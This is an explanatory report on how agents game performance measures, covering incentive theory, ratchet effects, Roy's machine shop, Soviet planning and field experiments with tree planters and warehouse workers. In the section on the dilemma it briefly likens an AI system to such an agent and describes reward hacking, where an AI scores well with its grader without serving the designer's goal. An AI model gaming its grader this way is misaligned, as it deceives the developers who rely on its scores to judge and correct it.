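# Gaming performance measures when the payer can change them

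## How performance pay works and why the power to change the measure matters

Performance pay depends on a recorded result. Examples are a sum for each shirt sewn, a commission on sales, and a bonus for a clinic that keeps its costs below a set figure. Economists treat it as a problem between a principal and an agent. The principal, which is usually an employer but can be a government agency or a company training an AI model, sets the measure and rewards the agent according to it. The agent is the worker, firm or AI system being measured. The principal cannot watch everything the agent does, so it rewards something it can count and hopes that the count follows what it wants.

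Agents can exploit the gap between the measure and the principal's purpose. Gaming is any action that raises the agent's reward through the measure without serving that purpose, and it takes two forms. Inflating makes the measured result look better than the work behind it. Withholding lowers the measured result, because the agent produces or reveals less than it can to avoid a harder target or a lower rate later. Which form the principal faces depends partly on whether it can change the terms after seeing the results.

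### One sales force

CCU, Chile's largest producer and distributor of beverages, employs about 600 salespeople who visit shops and other customers. According to Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, about 65% of a salesperson's pay depends on performance, and four fifths of that depends on the ratio of the month's sales to a figure the company set beforehand.

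The measure here is the month's recorded sales. The target is the sales figure set beforehand, against which the reward is calculated. Commission starts at roughly 75% of the target and stops growing at 125%. CCU calls the target a "goal", but this report uses "goal" for what the principal wants and cannot fully measure, which here is presumably lasting, profitable business. A salesperson who talks a shopkeeper into a double order on the last day of the month raises the measure but may do nothing for the goal. When the difference between the two matters, the measure is a proxy.

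CCU could revise the rate, the target, or the definition of the measure. The rate is the amount paid for each unit of the measure, and the simplest kind is a piece rate, a fixed sum per unit of output. CCU could change the definition by, for instance, no longer counting orders that the shop later sends back.

In August 2016 the company changed how it set targets but not the payment schedule. Until then, supervisors in about half of the sales units had set targets as they saw fit, and some raised a salesperson's target sharply after a good month while others hardly raised it. The company then moved everyone to a published formula: 25% of last month's sales, 15% of the month before, 10% of the month before that, and 50% of the same month a year earlier. Resetting a target from the agent's own recent results is called rebasing. Because the four weights add up to one, an extra crate sold this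 March adds a total of one crate to the salesperson's targets, spread over the following twelve months.

### Inflating

In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to questions on the statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention the case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, but most of their paper concerns a subtler problem. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may, without cheating, shift her effort from curiosity and writing to the skills on the test. They show that when an unmeasured activity is essential and competes with measured work for the same attention, the best contract can be a flat wage with no incentive pay.

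They discuss outright manipulation only in a footnote, where they say that if manipulating the measure wastes resources, the principal should set the strength of pay by weighing that waste against the real work the pay induces. In a model published in 1992, George Baker reached the related conclusion that a principal with an imperfect proxy should tie pay to it less strongly than the textbook theory implies. A simplified version of the argument takes a few lines of algebra.

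Let e be useful effort and g be gaming, both counted in units of recorded output. The principal records e + g and cannot tell the parts from each other. Only e has any value, $1 a unit. The agent receives a fixed salary plus b for every recorded unit. Effort costs the agent e²/2 and gaming costs kg²/2, where a large k means that the measure is hard to fake. Leaving out the salary, which does not affect the choice, the agent maximises

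b(e + g) − e²/2 − kg²/2.

The agent adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it pays, so e = b. The same reasoning for gaming gives kg = b, or g = b/k.

The best b is the one that leaves most for the two parties together. The bonus itself only moves money between them, and the salary can make up for it in either direction, so what counts is the value of the work minus both costs:

b − b²/2 − b²/(2k).

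This is greatest when 1 − b − b/k = 0, which gives b = k/(1 + k). If nobody could game the measure, k would be infinite and b would be 1, so the agent would receive the full value of each unit. The best pay per unit is 0.8 when k = 4 and 0.2 when k = 0.25.

| | Pay per unit | Useful effort | Gaming | Recorded output | Value net of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming is costly (k = 4), best pay | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
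| Gaming is cheap (k = 0.25), best pay | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Gaming is cheap, pay left at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | −0.80 |

The first two workplaces have the same recorded output, so nobody could tell them apart from the record alone, but four fifths of the output is real in one and only one fifth in the other. The last row shows what happens when agents discover an easy way to inflate the measure and the principal keeps paying as before. Recorded output quadruples, but the arrangement as a whole now destroys value.

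The ratio of gaming to useful effort is g/e = 1/k at any pay rate, so a principal that cuts the rate reduces gaming and useful work in the same proportion. Moving the target does not change the ratio either, because with this kind of bonus it shifts total pay by a constant and does not affect the agent's choice. Only the third kind of revision, changing the definition so that the trick becomes harder or worthless, raises k.

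The algebra assumes that the principal knows k. In practice, the principal tends to learn it by seeing agents game the measure. In *Dynamics of Performance-Measurement Systems*, Courty and Marschke (2003) model how organisations discover gaming over time and revise their measures in response. They also present evidence from a job-training programme that is consistent with the model.

### Withholding

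Now suppose the record is accurate and the agent chooses only how much to produce. The bonus is b(q − T), where q is output and T is the target. Let b = $1, and let the effort of producing q units cost the agent the equivalent of q²/200 dollars. The hundredth unit then costs about $1, so under a fixed target the agent produces 100. As before, T affects the size of the bonus but not how hard the agent works.

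Rebasing adds a share λ of any excess over the target to the next period's target, and subtracts the same share of any shortfall. If the current target is T and output is q, the next target is T + λ(q − T). *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) called such target-setting "an almost universal feature of economic planning" and analysed how an enterprise would respond to it. Because producing more now raises later targets, the enterprise has a reason to hold back, and the resulting loss of output is called the ratchet effect.

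Take λ = 0.5. One more unit today earns the agent b. It also raises the next target by 0.5, the target after that by 0.25, then by 0.125 and so on, and each rise costs the agent b times that amount in lost bonus. Added up without discounting, the later losses come to exactly b. The agent has gained nothing except the delay, and so everything depends on how much the agent prefers money now. If a dollar next period is worth δ = 1/(1 + r) today, where r is the agent's discount rate, the effective reward for an extra unit is

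b × [1 − λδ − λ(1 − λ)δ² − λ(1 − λ)²δ³ − …] = b/(1 + λ/r).

The right-hand side is Weitzman's result. With δ = 0.9, r is 1/9 and λ/r is 4.5, so a nominal dollar is worth 1/5.5, or about $0.18. If the relationship lasts only two periods, first-period output affects only one later target, and the effective reward in that period is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = $0.55. The agent works until the marginal cost q/100 equals the effective reward, so output is 100 under a fixed target, 55 in the first of two periods, and 18 with an endless horizon.

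When the periods continue indefinitely, the target also settles at 18. The bonus shrinks to zero, but the target looks realistic to the principal because the agent meets it every period. If each unit is worth $1 to the principal, the value left after effort costs drops from $50 a period to about $16.50.

Real salespeople at CCU do hold back, but by much less than this. Bojilov and colleagues followed daily sales under the new formula. When a salesperson had reached between 90% and 100% of the month's target, daily sales were 11.8% lower than when the salesperson was below 80%. They were 18.1% lower between 100% and 110%, and 27.0% lower above 120%. The last figure is weak evidence of holding back, because commission stops growing at 125% and a salesperson near that cap has little reason to sell more, regardless of how it affects next month's target. The slowdown before the target is harder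 to explain by the cap. A union document from 2017 also described the company's target-setting as a "brake on sales".

The main estimate comes from the 2016 move to a uniform formula, which reduced ratcheting for salespeople under strict supervisors and increased it for those under lenient ones. Cutting a supervisor's ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average, and going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from average to high. The estimates suggest that abolishing ratcheting would raise sales by 34 to 39%. That would mean the salespeople were holding back a little over a quarter of what they could sell, compared with four fifths in the worked example. CCU is a dominant employer in its trade, and economists expect ratchet effects to be large in that setting.

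So the formula is better read as a description of how a patient, fully informed agent with a linear bonus would act than as a forecast. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) found that many warehouse workers entirely ignore the link between today's speed and tomorrow's target. The shape of the bonus also matters. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues) added a lump sum for reaching the target and found that managers then understate their capacity only under certain conditions. A rising target alone does not prove harm. *The Ratchet Effect* uses nine annual surveys of managers, from 2011 to 2019, to test whether managers see the next target as harder to reach after good results, and not just higher. Targets did rise after good years, but the surveys showed no sign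 that this weakened the managers' incentives.

### The dilemma

If a principal leaves its terms alone, agents have no reason to withhold, but they have time to look for easy tricks, and each one they find lowers k and moves the workplace towards the last row of the table. A principal that keeps revising its terms can close off the tricks, but its agents learn that a good result may prompt another revision, and they start to hide what they can do. The documented cases, from machine shops whose owners cut the piece rate to AI developers who keep correcting the grader (the program, model or person that scores an AI system's output), are largely tests of how severe this dilemma is. In AI, inflating is usually called reward hacking, meaning that the system scores well with its grader in ways that do not serve the designer's goal.

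In principle, some revisions to a performance measure are harmless. Redefining the measure so that a trick no longer counts removes the return to gaming and leaves the return to work. Raising the target because output was high reduces the return to both. The principal often cannot tell which of the two it is doing, because a jump in recorded output looks the same whether agents worked harder or found a shortcut. Agents have the same difficulty, and an honest worker whose target rises after someone else's fraud learns to be careful about raising output.

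Agents can also game a target when they negotiate it with the principal. Jensen (2003) argues in *Paying People to Lie* that tying pay to a budget or target leads agents to give the principal false information when the two sides set the figure, and to distort results when they have to meet it.

Few models contain both problems. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, built a two-period model with an agent of unknown ability. The principal can write a contract only on a distorted measure, but also observes the agent's true contribution and uses it to judge the agent's ability. Earlier work had suggested that a stronger ratchet effect calls for weaker incentive pay in the first period. In this model it can call for stronger incentive pay, because the agent puts less into the true contribution for fear of revealing ability, and the principal makes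 up for this by paying more on the distorted measure. That remedy is troubling when gaming takes little effort, for the reason shown in the table.

### Why a promise not to revise is hard to keep

The obvious cure for withholding is a credible promise not to change the terms for a stated time. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, point out that a principal never loses by being able to make such a promise, since it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, model a regulator and a firm that alone knows how efficient it is. A regulator that can bind itself offers the same scheme in both periods and chooses not to use what it learned in the first.

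The difficulty is that the employer gains by raising the target once the first period is over. The worker in the earlier example is paid $1 for each unit above the target, and her effort costs q²/200. With a target of zero, she makes 100 units, earns $100, and is $50 better off after the cost of her effort. Her employer now knows what she can do. If it sets the next target at 50, she will still make 100 units, because one more unit still pays $1, but she will earn only $50, which just covers her effort. The employer saves $50 and loses no output. Any promise not to raise the target has already had its effect on her first-period output, so keeping it would cost the employer $50 and bring no extra output.

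The worker can foresee this. If she had made 99 units instead of 100 in the first period, she would have been half a cent worse off, since the last unit cost her almost as much as it paid. An employer that took 99 for her best would then have set the target at 49.5, leaving her 50 cents better off in the second period. Because the gain is a hundred times the loss, she cuts her output, and keeps cutting well below 99. If the employer always sets the new target at half the output it saw, she makes 55 units in the first period. This is the earlier two-period case with λ = 0.5.

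Laffont and Tirole analyse in full the case of a shrewder employer who allows for the shading. They prove that if the regulator cannot commit to future terms, no first-period scheme, however generous, gets every type of firm to reveal its efficiency, because each would rather pass for a slightly less efficient one. Firms of different efficiency bunch on the same results, so the regulator learns little. Gibbons (1987) had similarly shown in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* that no pay scheme can stop a shop-floor worker from restricting output if the worker knows things about the job that the firm does not, the firm cannot see effort, and neither side can commit to future behaviour.

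Stronger pay can offset the ratchet, but only if the firm can commit to it for the long term. In the endless example, a bonus of $5.50 a unit has an effective value of $1 and brings output back to 100, and the economist Edward Lazear argued along these lines. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, notes that this argument depends on long-term commitment, as Gibbons had shown. The worker has to believe that the firm will still pay the $5.50 after it has seen what she can do. Weitzman's formula also relies on a promise, since the agent knows λ in advance and the principal sticks to it. Freixas and colleagues thought this unrealistic for planned economies, where planners mostly did not bind themselves to any rule of revision. A planner can change the scheme at will, or leave office, and the successor may not feel bound by it. Writing down years of terms in advance is difficult, especially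 when the planner expects to learn things along the way that the terms would have to cover.

Bhaskar also looks at whether leaving the agent some of the surplus could help. A similar idea in workplaces is gain-sharing, where the principal pays agents an agreed share of the savings or extra output they produce, though this again relies on the principal keeping a promise.

Commitment also has a drawback, because a principal that has promised to change nothing must keep paying 0.8 a unit after k has fallen to 0.25. It could make a narrower promise to hold the rate and the target while keeping the right to redefine the measure, but it is less clear whether agents would believe that promise. If CCU held every target fixed and then stopped counting some class of orders, its salespeople would have to sell more to earn the same, and they would have good reason to call that a higher target.

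## Machine shops and Soviet factories that hid what they could produce

Many piece-rate workers have assumed that any employer would soon cut a generous rate. The best-known record of how such workers behave is by the American sociologist Donald Roy, whose articles, published from 1952 onward, are collected in French as *Un sociologue à l'usine*. In 1944 Roy took a job as a machine operator in a metalworking plant near Chicago, with no plan to study it. A month later he began writing daily notes on what happened around him and recording his own output and earnings, and he continued until August 1945. The shop had just over a hundred workers. Roy worked the evening shift, from three until eleven, when fewer supervisors were present.

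### A ceiling on good jobs and loafing on bad ones

The company timed each job, set a price per piece, and guaranteed 85 cents an hour to anyone whose piece earnings came to less. When the price was generous, the men worked until they had earned about $1.25 for each hour of the shift, or $10 in all, and then stopped or slowed down. They loafed on jobs where the price was hopelessly low and took the guaranteed 85 cents an hour.

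A fast worker who could make $1.60 an hour on a generous job would reach $10 after six and a quarter hours, then spend more than a fifth of the shift looking busy.

The men told Roy why they stopped at $1.25 an hour. One said that if he turned in $1.50, the methods department would re-time the job the next day and halve the price, leaving him to work for 85 cents. Eight hours at $1.50 bring in $2 more than eight hours at $1.25. At half the price, the faster pace earns only 75 cents an hour, so he falls back on the guaranteed 85 cents and makes $3.20 less per shift than at the ceiling. If an operator expected twenty more shifts on the job and saw one chance in ten of a re-timing, he would face an expected loss of $64 × 0.1, or $6.40, for a gain of $2.

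The company would not have gained much from such a cut either. At half the price the job would be hopeless, and an operator who used to stop at $10 worth of work would no longer have a reason to do even that much.

Loafing on the badly priced jobs has a different cause. If a man working as hard as he can makes only 80 cents an hour, the piece rate pays him nothing extra for the effort, whatever he expects the company to do later. A believable promise never to cut a price would have raised output on the generously priced jobs but would not have changed this loafing. Roy stressed that keeping to the group's "bogey", or ceiling, was only one of several kinds of restriction in the shop. But in a later article he also described operators and other groups of workers breaking company rules together to produce more.

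### Was it really fear of a rate cut?

Some workers restricted output without a union. Mathewson (1931), an engineer, collected cases from non-union workers across a range of plants and industries in *Restriction of output among unorganized workers*. He rejected the opinion, often held by managers of the period, that unions were to blame. His cases cannot show what share of workers held back. Roy's plant, which had had a union since 1937, suggests that unions did not cure the problem either. British workers in trades as different as glass and shoemaking also limited their output between 1850 and 1920.

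Why workers held back output was more controversial. Researchers at Western Electric's Hawthorne works, also near Chicago, had watched men in the Bank Wiring Room keep their output steady, well below what fatigue would have allowed. These men, too, said they feared rate cuts. The investigators thought this was a rationalisation and that the men were really protecting their group from outside interference. Elton Mayo, the Harvard professor who led the later stages of the research, thought workers restricted output because they failed to understand management. Roy thought Mayo had simply assumed that what management prescribed was good.

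The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A promise to hold the rate should work if the men limit their output to protect that rate, provided they believe the promise. It will not change output much if they are trying to keep the group together.

Roy's observations fit the economic explanation better, since the same men in the same group stopped at a ceiling where the price was generous and ignored the ceiling where it was poor. But the economic explanation still depends on group pressure, because the man who turns in $1.50 keeps all of the extra $2, while everyone who runs the job afterwards, including the day-shift operator on the same machine, shares the cost of a re-timing. Each of them would be tempted to go over the ceiling if the others did not object. Social pressure and economic interest are therefore probably compatible here, and an investigator who sees men scolding a fast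 worker cannot tell from that alone which is the cause.

The setting was also unusual. In his introduction to the French collection, Jean-Michel Chapoulie complains that nearly everyone who cites Roy ignores the date. The war had expanded the plant from about 750 employees in 1939 to 4,000 in 1944. Labour was so short that the company hardly ever dismissed anyone, and Roy noted one worker who wanted to be fired and got a transfer instead. A national agreement limited wage rises, and a worker who quit needed a certificate before another firm could hire him, which in 1944 meant a wait of sixty days. An operator therefore had little to fear from loafing on 85 cents an hour. In a slump, the threat of dismissal might have stopped some of the loafing, but it would also have given the men a new reason to make the work last. Chapoulie thinks that workers in other places and times also resist in a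 variety of ways, but that the details of Roy's findings do not carry over directly.

*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016), a paper on a laboratory work task, describes the workplace evidence as ample but anecdotal. This is partly because holding back is hard to identify. An observer can count what a worker makes but has to guess what he could have made. Roy could judge this better than most because he ran the machine himself, but his experience gives a good estimate for one operator and a much rougher one for a hundred.

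### Booking the time to another job

Roy's men kept the record low by producing less. A Manchester University study from the 1950s reported that workers in a British engineering workshop changed the record without changing the work, a practice they called "cross-booking". The study was very probably by Tom Lupton, who took factory jobs in two workplaces in 1955 and 1956 to see why workers fell short of what managers expected. That research led to his book *On the Shop Floor*.

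The firm used time study to set an allowed time for each job and paid a man a bonus according to how much of it he saved. Some allowed times were loose, so he could save a lot with little effort, and others were tight. The men filled in their own time sheets. When a man finished a loose job early, he declared only part of the saving, "banked" the rest, and later booked those hours to a tight job.

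Suppose a man earns a bonus proportional to the hours he saves. He spends eight hours on a loose job with an allowance of twelve hours, then eight hours on a tight job with an allowance of eight.

| | Time allowed | Time taken | Saving, booked honestly | Time booked | Saving on the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose job | 12 h | 8 h | 4 h (33%) | 9 h 36 min | 2 h 24 min (20%) |
| Tight job | 8 h | 8 h | none | 6 h 24 min | 1 h 36 min (20%) |
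| Both | 20 h | 16 h | 4 h (20%) | 16 h | 4 h (20%) |

The machinist saves four hours in total whether or not he cross-books, so he earns the same bonus over the two jobs. Cross-booking spreads that bonus evenly, which helps him because he can't predict whether next week's jobs will be loose or tight. It also hides the loose allowance from the time-study office.

Honest booking need not have hurt him. A firm that wanted every job to yield a saving of 20% would cut the loose allowance from twelve hours to ten and raise the tight one from eight to ten, leaving him with the same twenty hours. He would lose only if the firm was quicker to cut loose allowances than to raise tight ones, which is what the men expected. Cross-booking works against them here, because it makes the tight job look fair too and so destroys the evidence they would need to get its allowance raised.

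The men were withholding on one line of the time sheet and inflating on another. The firm lost no output that day, but it could not use its records for planning or setting prices, because both lines were wrong even though the total was right.

The evidence here includes wage records as well as what workers said. The investigators compared the records of the men who cross-booked with those of the few who booked straight and found that the cross-bookers' earnings were steadier. This supports the claim that cross-booking smoothed earnings, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison does not test the claim that honest booking would have led to rate cuts.

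### Soviet managers and next year's plan

A whole factory can behave like Roy's machine operator if someone above it sets the target. Berliner (1957), in *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, described how Soviet managers hid spare capacity from the planners and avoided beating the plan by too much. Managers earned premiums for meeting and exceeding the plan, but the authorities set new plans largely from past results. Weitzman later turned this way of setting plans into a formula.

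Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet system, quotes one firm's head of planning, who asked why he should "go in for charity" and tell the higher authorities what the plant could produce. Cliff adds that badly run factories often got low targets while efficient ones got a heavier burden.

Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year and has a plan of 100. If the manager delivers 120 and the planners make that the new plan, he will need a perfect year every year to earn another premium. If he delivers 103 and the plan rises by 3% a year, he can beat it by 3% for six years before he reaches his real limit. The planners see steady growth slightly above plan, and they can't tell from the output figures whether the factory's capacity is really growing by 3% a year.

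Soviet managers also had reason to keep spare capacity as insurance, because supplies often arrived late or not at all. A manager with a reserve could make up a lost month, so he would have wanted an easy plan even if the planners had promised never to raise it. Insurance can explain why a manager understates capacity when he bargains over the plan. It explains less well why he would avoid a large over-fulfilment late in a good year, when most of the risk has passed, unless he is saving finished goods for the next one. Avoiding over-fulfilment is therefore better evidence of a ratchet than understating capacity is, though Soviet planners' later attempts to make managers reveal capacity had to deal with both.

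Berliner could not visit the factories. He spent seven months with former Soviet citizens living as displaced persons in Germany, and drew on interviews with them and on published Soviet materials. People who had left, or had no wish to return, may have remembered the system at its worst. But they also had less to fear from admitting to tricks than a serving manager, which is a considerable advantage on this subject. The interviews can establish that managers knew the practice of hiding capacity and thought it sensible, but not how much output the country lost.

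### Why competition can force the cut

According to Cliff, the concealment particularly harmed technical progress. A new method raises output visibly and permanently, so it is the kind of gain a planner is most likely to build into the target. Carmichael and Macleod (2000), in *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect*, start from the same problem in capitalist firms. Firms seem to cut piece rates whenever workers earn too much, and workers respond by restricting output and keeping good ideas to themselves, even though better techniques would let them make more pieces and earn more if the rate stayed the same.

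Carmichael and Macleod argue that the outcome is inevitable in a competitive environment, even if employers are not greedy or short-sighted. Gibbons had shown that output restriction follows when neither side can commit itself, and Carmichael and Macleod's argument helps identify which firms will be unable to commit.

A simplified example shows how competition can have this effect. A worker makes 100 pieces a day at 10 cents each and earns $10. The firm makes a profit of 2 cents on each piece. She invents a fixture, a device that holds the work in place, which lets her make 150 pieces a day. At the old rate, she earns $15 and the firm's profit on her work rises from $2 to $3.

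Now a rival copies the fixture and hires someone at the usual $10 a day. The rival's labour cost is 6⅔ cents a piece, so it can cut its price by 3⅓ cents. The first firm has a margin of only 2 cents. If it matches the price and keeps its promise to the worker, it loses money on every piece. It can cut her rate or lose the business. She can foresee this, so she keeps the fixture to herself.

A firm sheltered from such rivals can choose whether to cut the rate. Suppose each job lasts a year and the next one brings a new opportunity for an idea of the same value. Cutting the rate saves the firm $5 a day this year, but workers will hide their ideas from then on, and the firm gives up $1 a day in every later year. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar a year forever is worth $10 today, so the firm does better to keep its word. At 25% it is worth only $4, so the firm does better to cut. A firm that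 expects to close or be sold soon is in much the same position as one with a high discount rate, because future ideas are worth little to it.

This condition is harder to meet than having good intentions. The firm needs profits that competition will not take away, and it must expect to be around long enough to collect them. Its workers must also know both of these things.

### Two places where workers believed the promise

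Carmichael and Macleod say their predictions agree with the histories of cotton spinning in nineteenth-century England and of Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker in Cleveland, Ohio.

*Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* cites "Invisible Handshakes in Lancashire", a 1986 article on the cotton industry by the historian Michael Huberman. An invisible handshake is an understanding that no court will enforce but that each side expects the other to honour. In time, the Lancashire mill towns also had printed lists of piece prices, which employers and spinners negotiated for a whole district. Such a list makes a cut easy to see and gives the spinners of every mill a reason to resist it. It also deals with the rival in the example, because a neighbouring mill that has to pay the listed price cannot use the same technique with cheaper labour. This restrains competition within the district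 but gives no protection against mills outside it.

Lincoln Electric promised on its own that it would not lower a piece rate because a worker earned a lot, and would set a new one only when the method of production changed. As with the narrower promise discussed earlier, workers have to be able to tell a permitted revision from a disguised cut. They can check whether there is a new machine much more easily than they can check a manager's opinion that the old rate was too generous. But an employer could still make a small change of method as an excuse for a large cut.

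Other parts of the system made the excuse less attractive. Lincoln paid a large yearly bonus out of profits, so workers shared in what their extra output earned. It also eventually guaranteed employment to its established workers, which addressed their fear that working faster would put them or a colleague out of a job. The longer the company kept to these rules, the more it stood to lose by breaking them, and a worker deciding whether to reveal a quicker method could look at how the company had treated others.

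Many American union agreements also came to include explicit bans on rate cutting. A ban helps when the employer lowers the rate for an unchanged job, but it helps less when the two sides disagree about whether the job has changed.

Neither history is a strict test of the theory. Lincoln differed from other manufacturers in its bonus, its job security and the kind of people who chose to work there, so nobody can tell from this one company how much of its success came from the promise about piece rates. Both cases fit the model, but they provide little evidence about sheltered firms that could have kept such a promise and cut the rates anyway.

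*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) seems to point the other way. It found in an experiment that labour-market competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. The two results may concern different kinds of secret. A worker who is naturally fast takes her speed with her if she leaves, so an employer that cuts her pay can lose her to a rival. But the fixture stays on the bench, and anyone can use it once the employer has seen it.

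## Tree planters and warehouse workers under rates that could be revised

An experiment can show how much workers hold back by comparing the same job with and without a promise not to change the terms. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, did this at a tree-planting firm and found that planters cut their output sharply without the promise. Two much larger experiments in a warehouse found almost no reaction.

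### Sixteen cents a tree, with a chance of more

The firm pays its planters by the tree. Steep or rocky ground slows them down, so the manager normally inspects each block of land, sets a rate to suit it, and keeps that rate until the crew has finished. In June 2010 he changed this routine on two blocks. He told the crews that he hadn't had time to inspect the land, but that it seemed similar to a block they had planted about two weeks earlier at 16 cents a tree, so they would start at 16 cents. After two or three days he would compare their average output with the output on the earlier block. If it was lower, he would raise the rate and apply the increase to every tree they had planted on the new block. He did not say how large the increase would be.

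In fact he had picked the old and new blocks as matching pairs, so any increase in the rate would be pure gain for the planters. They did not know they were in an experiment. They hoped for a higher rate, while Roy's machinists feared a cut, but both had the same incentive to hold back, because low output now brings better terms later.

One block was expected to take eight planters ten days, and the other would take fifteen planters five days. Planters should hold back more on the longer block. Suppose a planter who can manage 1,800 trees a day plants only 1,500 a day during the trial. If the rate then rises from 16 to 20 cents a tree, she earns $300 for each trial day, compared with $288 at full speed under the old rate, and $360 for each later day. She ends up $540 ahead with three trial days out of ten, and $240 ahead with two out of five. If the manager leaves the rate alone, she loses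 $48 for each trial day, or $144 on the long block and $96 on the short one. Her possible gain is therefore $3.75 for each dollar at risk on the long block and $2.50 on the short one.

The manager did raise the rate to 20 cents on both blocks. The table gives the average number of trees per planter per day.

| | Earlier block, 16 cents promised | Trial days, 16 cents with a possible rise | After the rise to 20 cents |
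|---|---|---|---|
| Long block (8 planters) | 1,821 | 1,246 | 1,650 |
| Short block (15 planters) | 1,667 | 1,566 | 1,910 |

Output fell by 32% on the long block and by 6% on the short one, though the smaller fall could easily be due to chance. After Bellemare and Shearer adjusted for temperature, rainfall and differences between planters, the falls were about 40% on the long block, about 15% on the short one and 19% for the two together.

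The 40% is probably too high. It comes from dividing the adjusted fall on the long block, 571 trees, by the regression's constant, 1,443. That constant is the estimated output on a rainless day with temperatures of zero, rather than the planters' average on the earlier block. Their average there was 1,821 trees, so the fall was 31%. This is consistent with the unadjusted fall and with the 30% in the paper's introduction.

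The problem on the short block is the weather adjustment, which turns a fall of 6% into one of 15%. The short block and its matching control supplied only eight days of planting, from which the regression has to estimate three weather effects as well as the differences between the periods. It estimates that one extra degree in the daily minimum temperature adds 149 trees per planter, about seven times the estimate for the long block. The short block is therefore weak evidence that the planters held back at all.

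The paper also has smaller discrepancies. The short block is listed as six days in the introduction but five in the description of the design. Planting after the trial on the long block is listed as ten days in the text but seventeen in the table of averages, apparently because the firm unexpectedly added neighbouring land. Bellemare and Shearer released the paper in three working-paper series in 2014, and the economics index IDEAS lists no journal version.

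Even so, a fall of around 30% on the long block is very large. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, found that tree planters produce 20% more on piece rates than on fixed wages. Removing the piece rate would therefore reduce output by about a sixth. The long-block crew's output fell by nearly twice that, so a lack of motivation can't fully explain the drop. They seem to have treated each extra tree during the trial as a net loss, because it put the rise at risk.

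The planters' reasons for slowing down so much are less clear. Under the manager's rule, the rate would rise if their average fell at all below the earlier block's, so a drop of a few per cent should have been enough. But they did not know how big the rise would be, and may have thought that a larger drop would bring a larger rise. Their output also stayed about 9% below its earlier level after the rate per tree went up by a quarter. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters may have been content with a certain daily income, or reluctant to show the manager that they had misled him.

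Comparing the two blocks can't isolate the effect of a longer horizon, because the long block also had about half as many planters. Each planter therefore had more influence on the average, and the crew could agree on a pace more easily. The firm also always used the promised rate first instead of randomising the order.

A later experiment, reported in *Workers responses to piece-rate reductions and increases* (Amouzou Agbe and Shearer, 2022, *Canadian Journal of Economics*), comes closer to the classic fear of a rate cut. The firm started planters at an unusually high rate that it might later reduce. They withheld output while a cut was still possible but not after the cut, which still left their rate above normal. A ratchet effect would produce this pattern, since holding back has no purpose once the firm has decided.

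### A warehouse where almost nobody slowed down

The warehouse workers in the study by Abeler and colleagues collected products for online orders and scanned each one. For about its first year, the warehouse paid only an hourly wage. The company then added a weekly bonus based on a worker's scans divided by a target rate. If the target was 100 scans an hour, a worker who scanned 100 items earned credit for one standard hour. The bonus started above a minimum level of credit, stopped growing at a cap, and averaged about 10% of weekly salary.

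At first the targets were fixed, and the company promised to give plenty of notice before changing them. Output rose by about 12.5% compared with a second warehouse whose pay scheme had not changed. This indicates that the workers cared about the bonus, although the comparison was not randomised.

The company then wanted to reset targets based on workers' recent speeds, and agreed to test the idea on 1,294 new workers, who joined in weekly cohorts over 40 weeks. Abeler and colleagues randomly assigned them to two groups, which had the same targets in weeks 4 to 6. The 631 treated workers knew that their targets for weeks 7 to 9 would be halfway between their own speed in weeks 4 to 6 and the average speed of experienced staff. The other 663 knew that their targets would not depend on their speed in weeks 4 to 6.

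Suppose the experienced staff average 100 scans an hour. A treated worker who does 110 in weeks 4 to 6 gets a target of 105 for the next three weeks, during which each scan counts for nearly 5% less. She gains 10% more credit in the first period and loses almost half of that gain in the next.

The treated workers slowed down by 0.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.2% fall to a 1.0% rise, so a large reaction is very unlikely. Many warehouse workers leave early and would never have faced the new target, but the result hardly changes for those who stayed beyond week 9. In their sixth week they were 0.5% slower than the comparison group, which could also easily be due to chance.

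Abeler and colleagues estimated how much a well-informed worker should have slowed down by fitting a model of effort to workers' response to the original bonus and their speed in weeks 7 to 9. These two facts weren't enough to determine the model's three unknowns, which include how much people work for reasons other than money, so the researchers calculated the best response for a wide range of combinations of values that fit the data. The smallest predicted slowdown was 5.5%, and some combinations gave far larger ones.

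Fear of dismissal seems unlikely to explain why new workers kept up their speed. The company's policy was not to dismiss people for being slow, and a worker could fall 30% below the average before attracting attention. Dismissals were rare and had no significant link to speed. Even when Abeler and colleagues assumed that nobody would dare slow down by more than 20%, the model predicted a much bigger reaction than they saw.

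The second experiment covered 1,447 workers and lasted ten months. Every month, the company reset the target for each warehouse area based on the average speed of randomly chosen workers, whom it called rate setters. The new target applied to everyone, not just the rate setters. The rate setters slowed by about 1.0%, which is only marginally distinguishable from zero. By the end, the estimate had reached 1.3%, but the trend was not significant.

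The 5.5% benchmark does not apply to this second trial, because a rate setter who slowed down bore the whole loss of bonus that month but shared the benefit of the lower target with everyone in the area. Even rate setters who understood the rule well had little reason to slow down alone. The first trial is stronger evidence that workers overlooked the ratchet, because a worker who slowed down there received the whole benefit.

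### The same ratchet in a simpler form

To see whether workers had missed the incentive or decided to ignore it, Abeler and colleagues invited staff from the warehouse to an online experiment, and 430 took part. The task was to click a button as often as possible in 90 seconds. The researchers told participants that the company would not see individual answers, so their results could not affect their reputation or get them dismissed.

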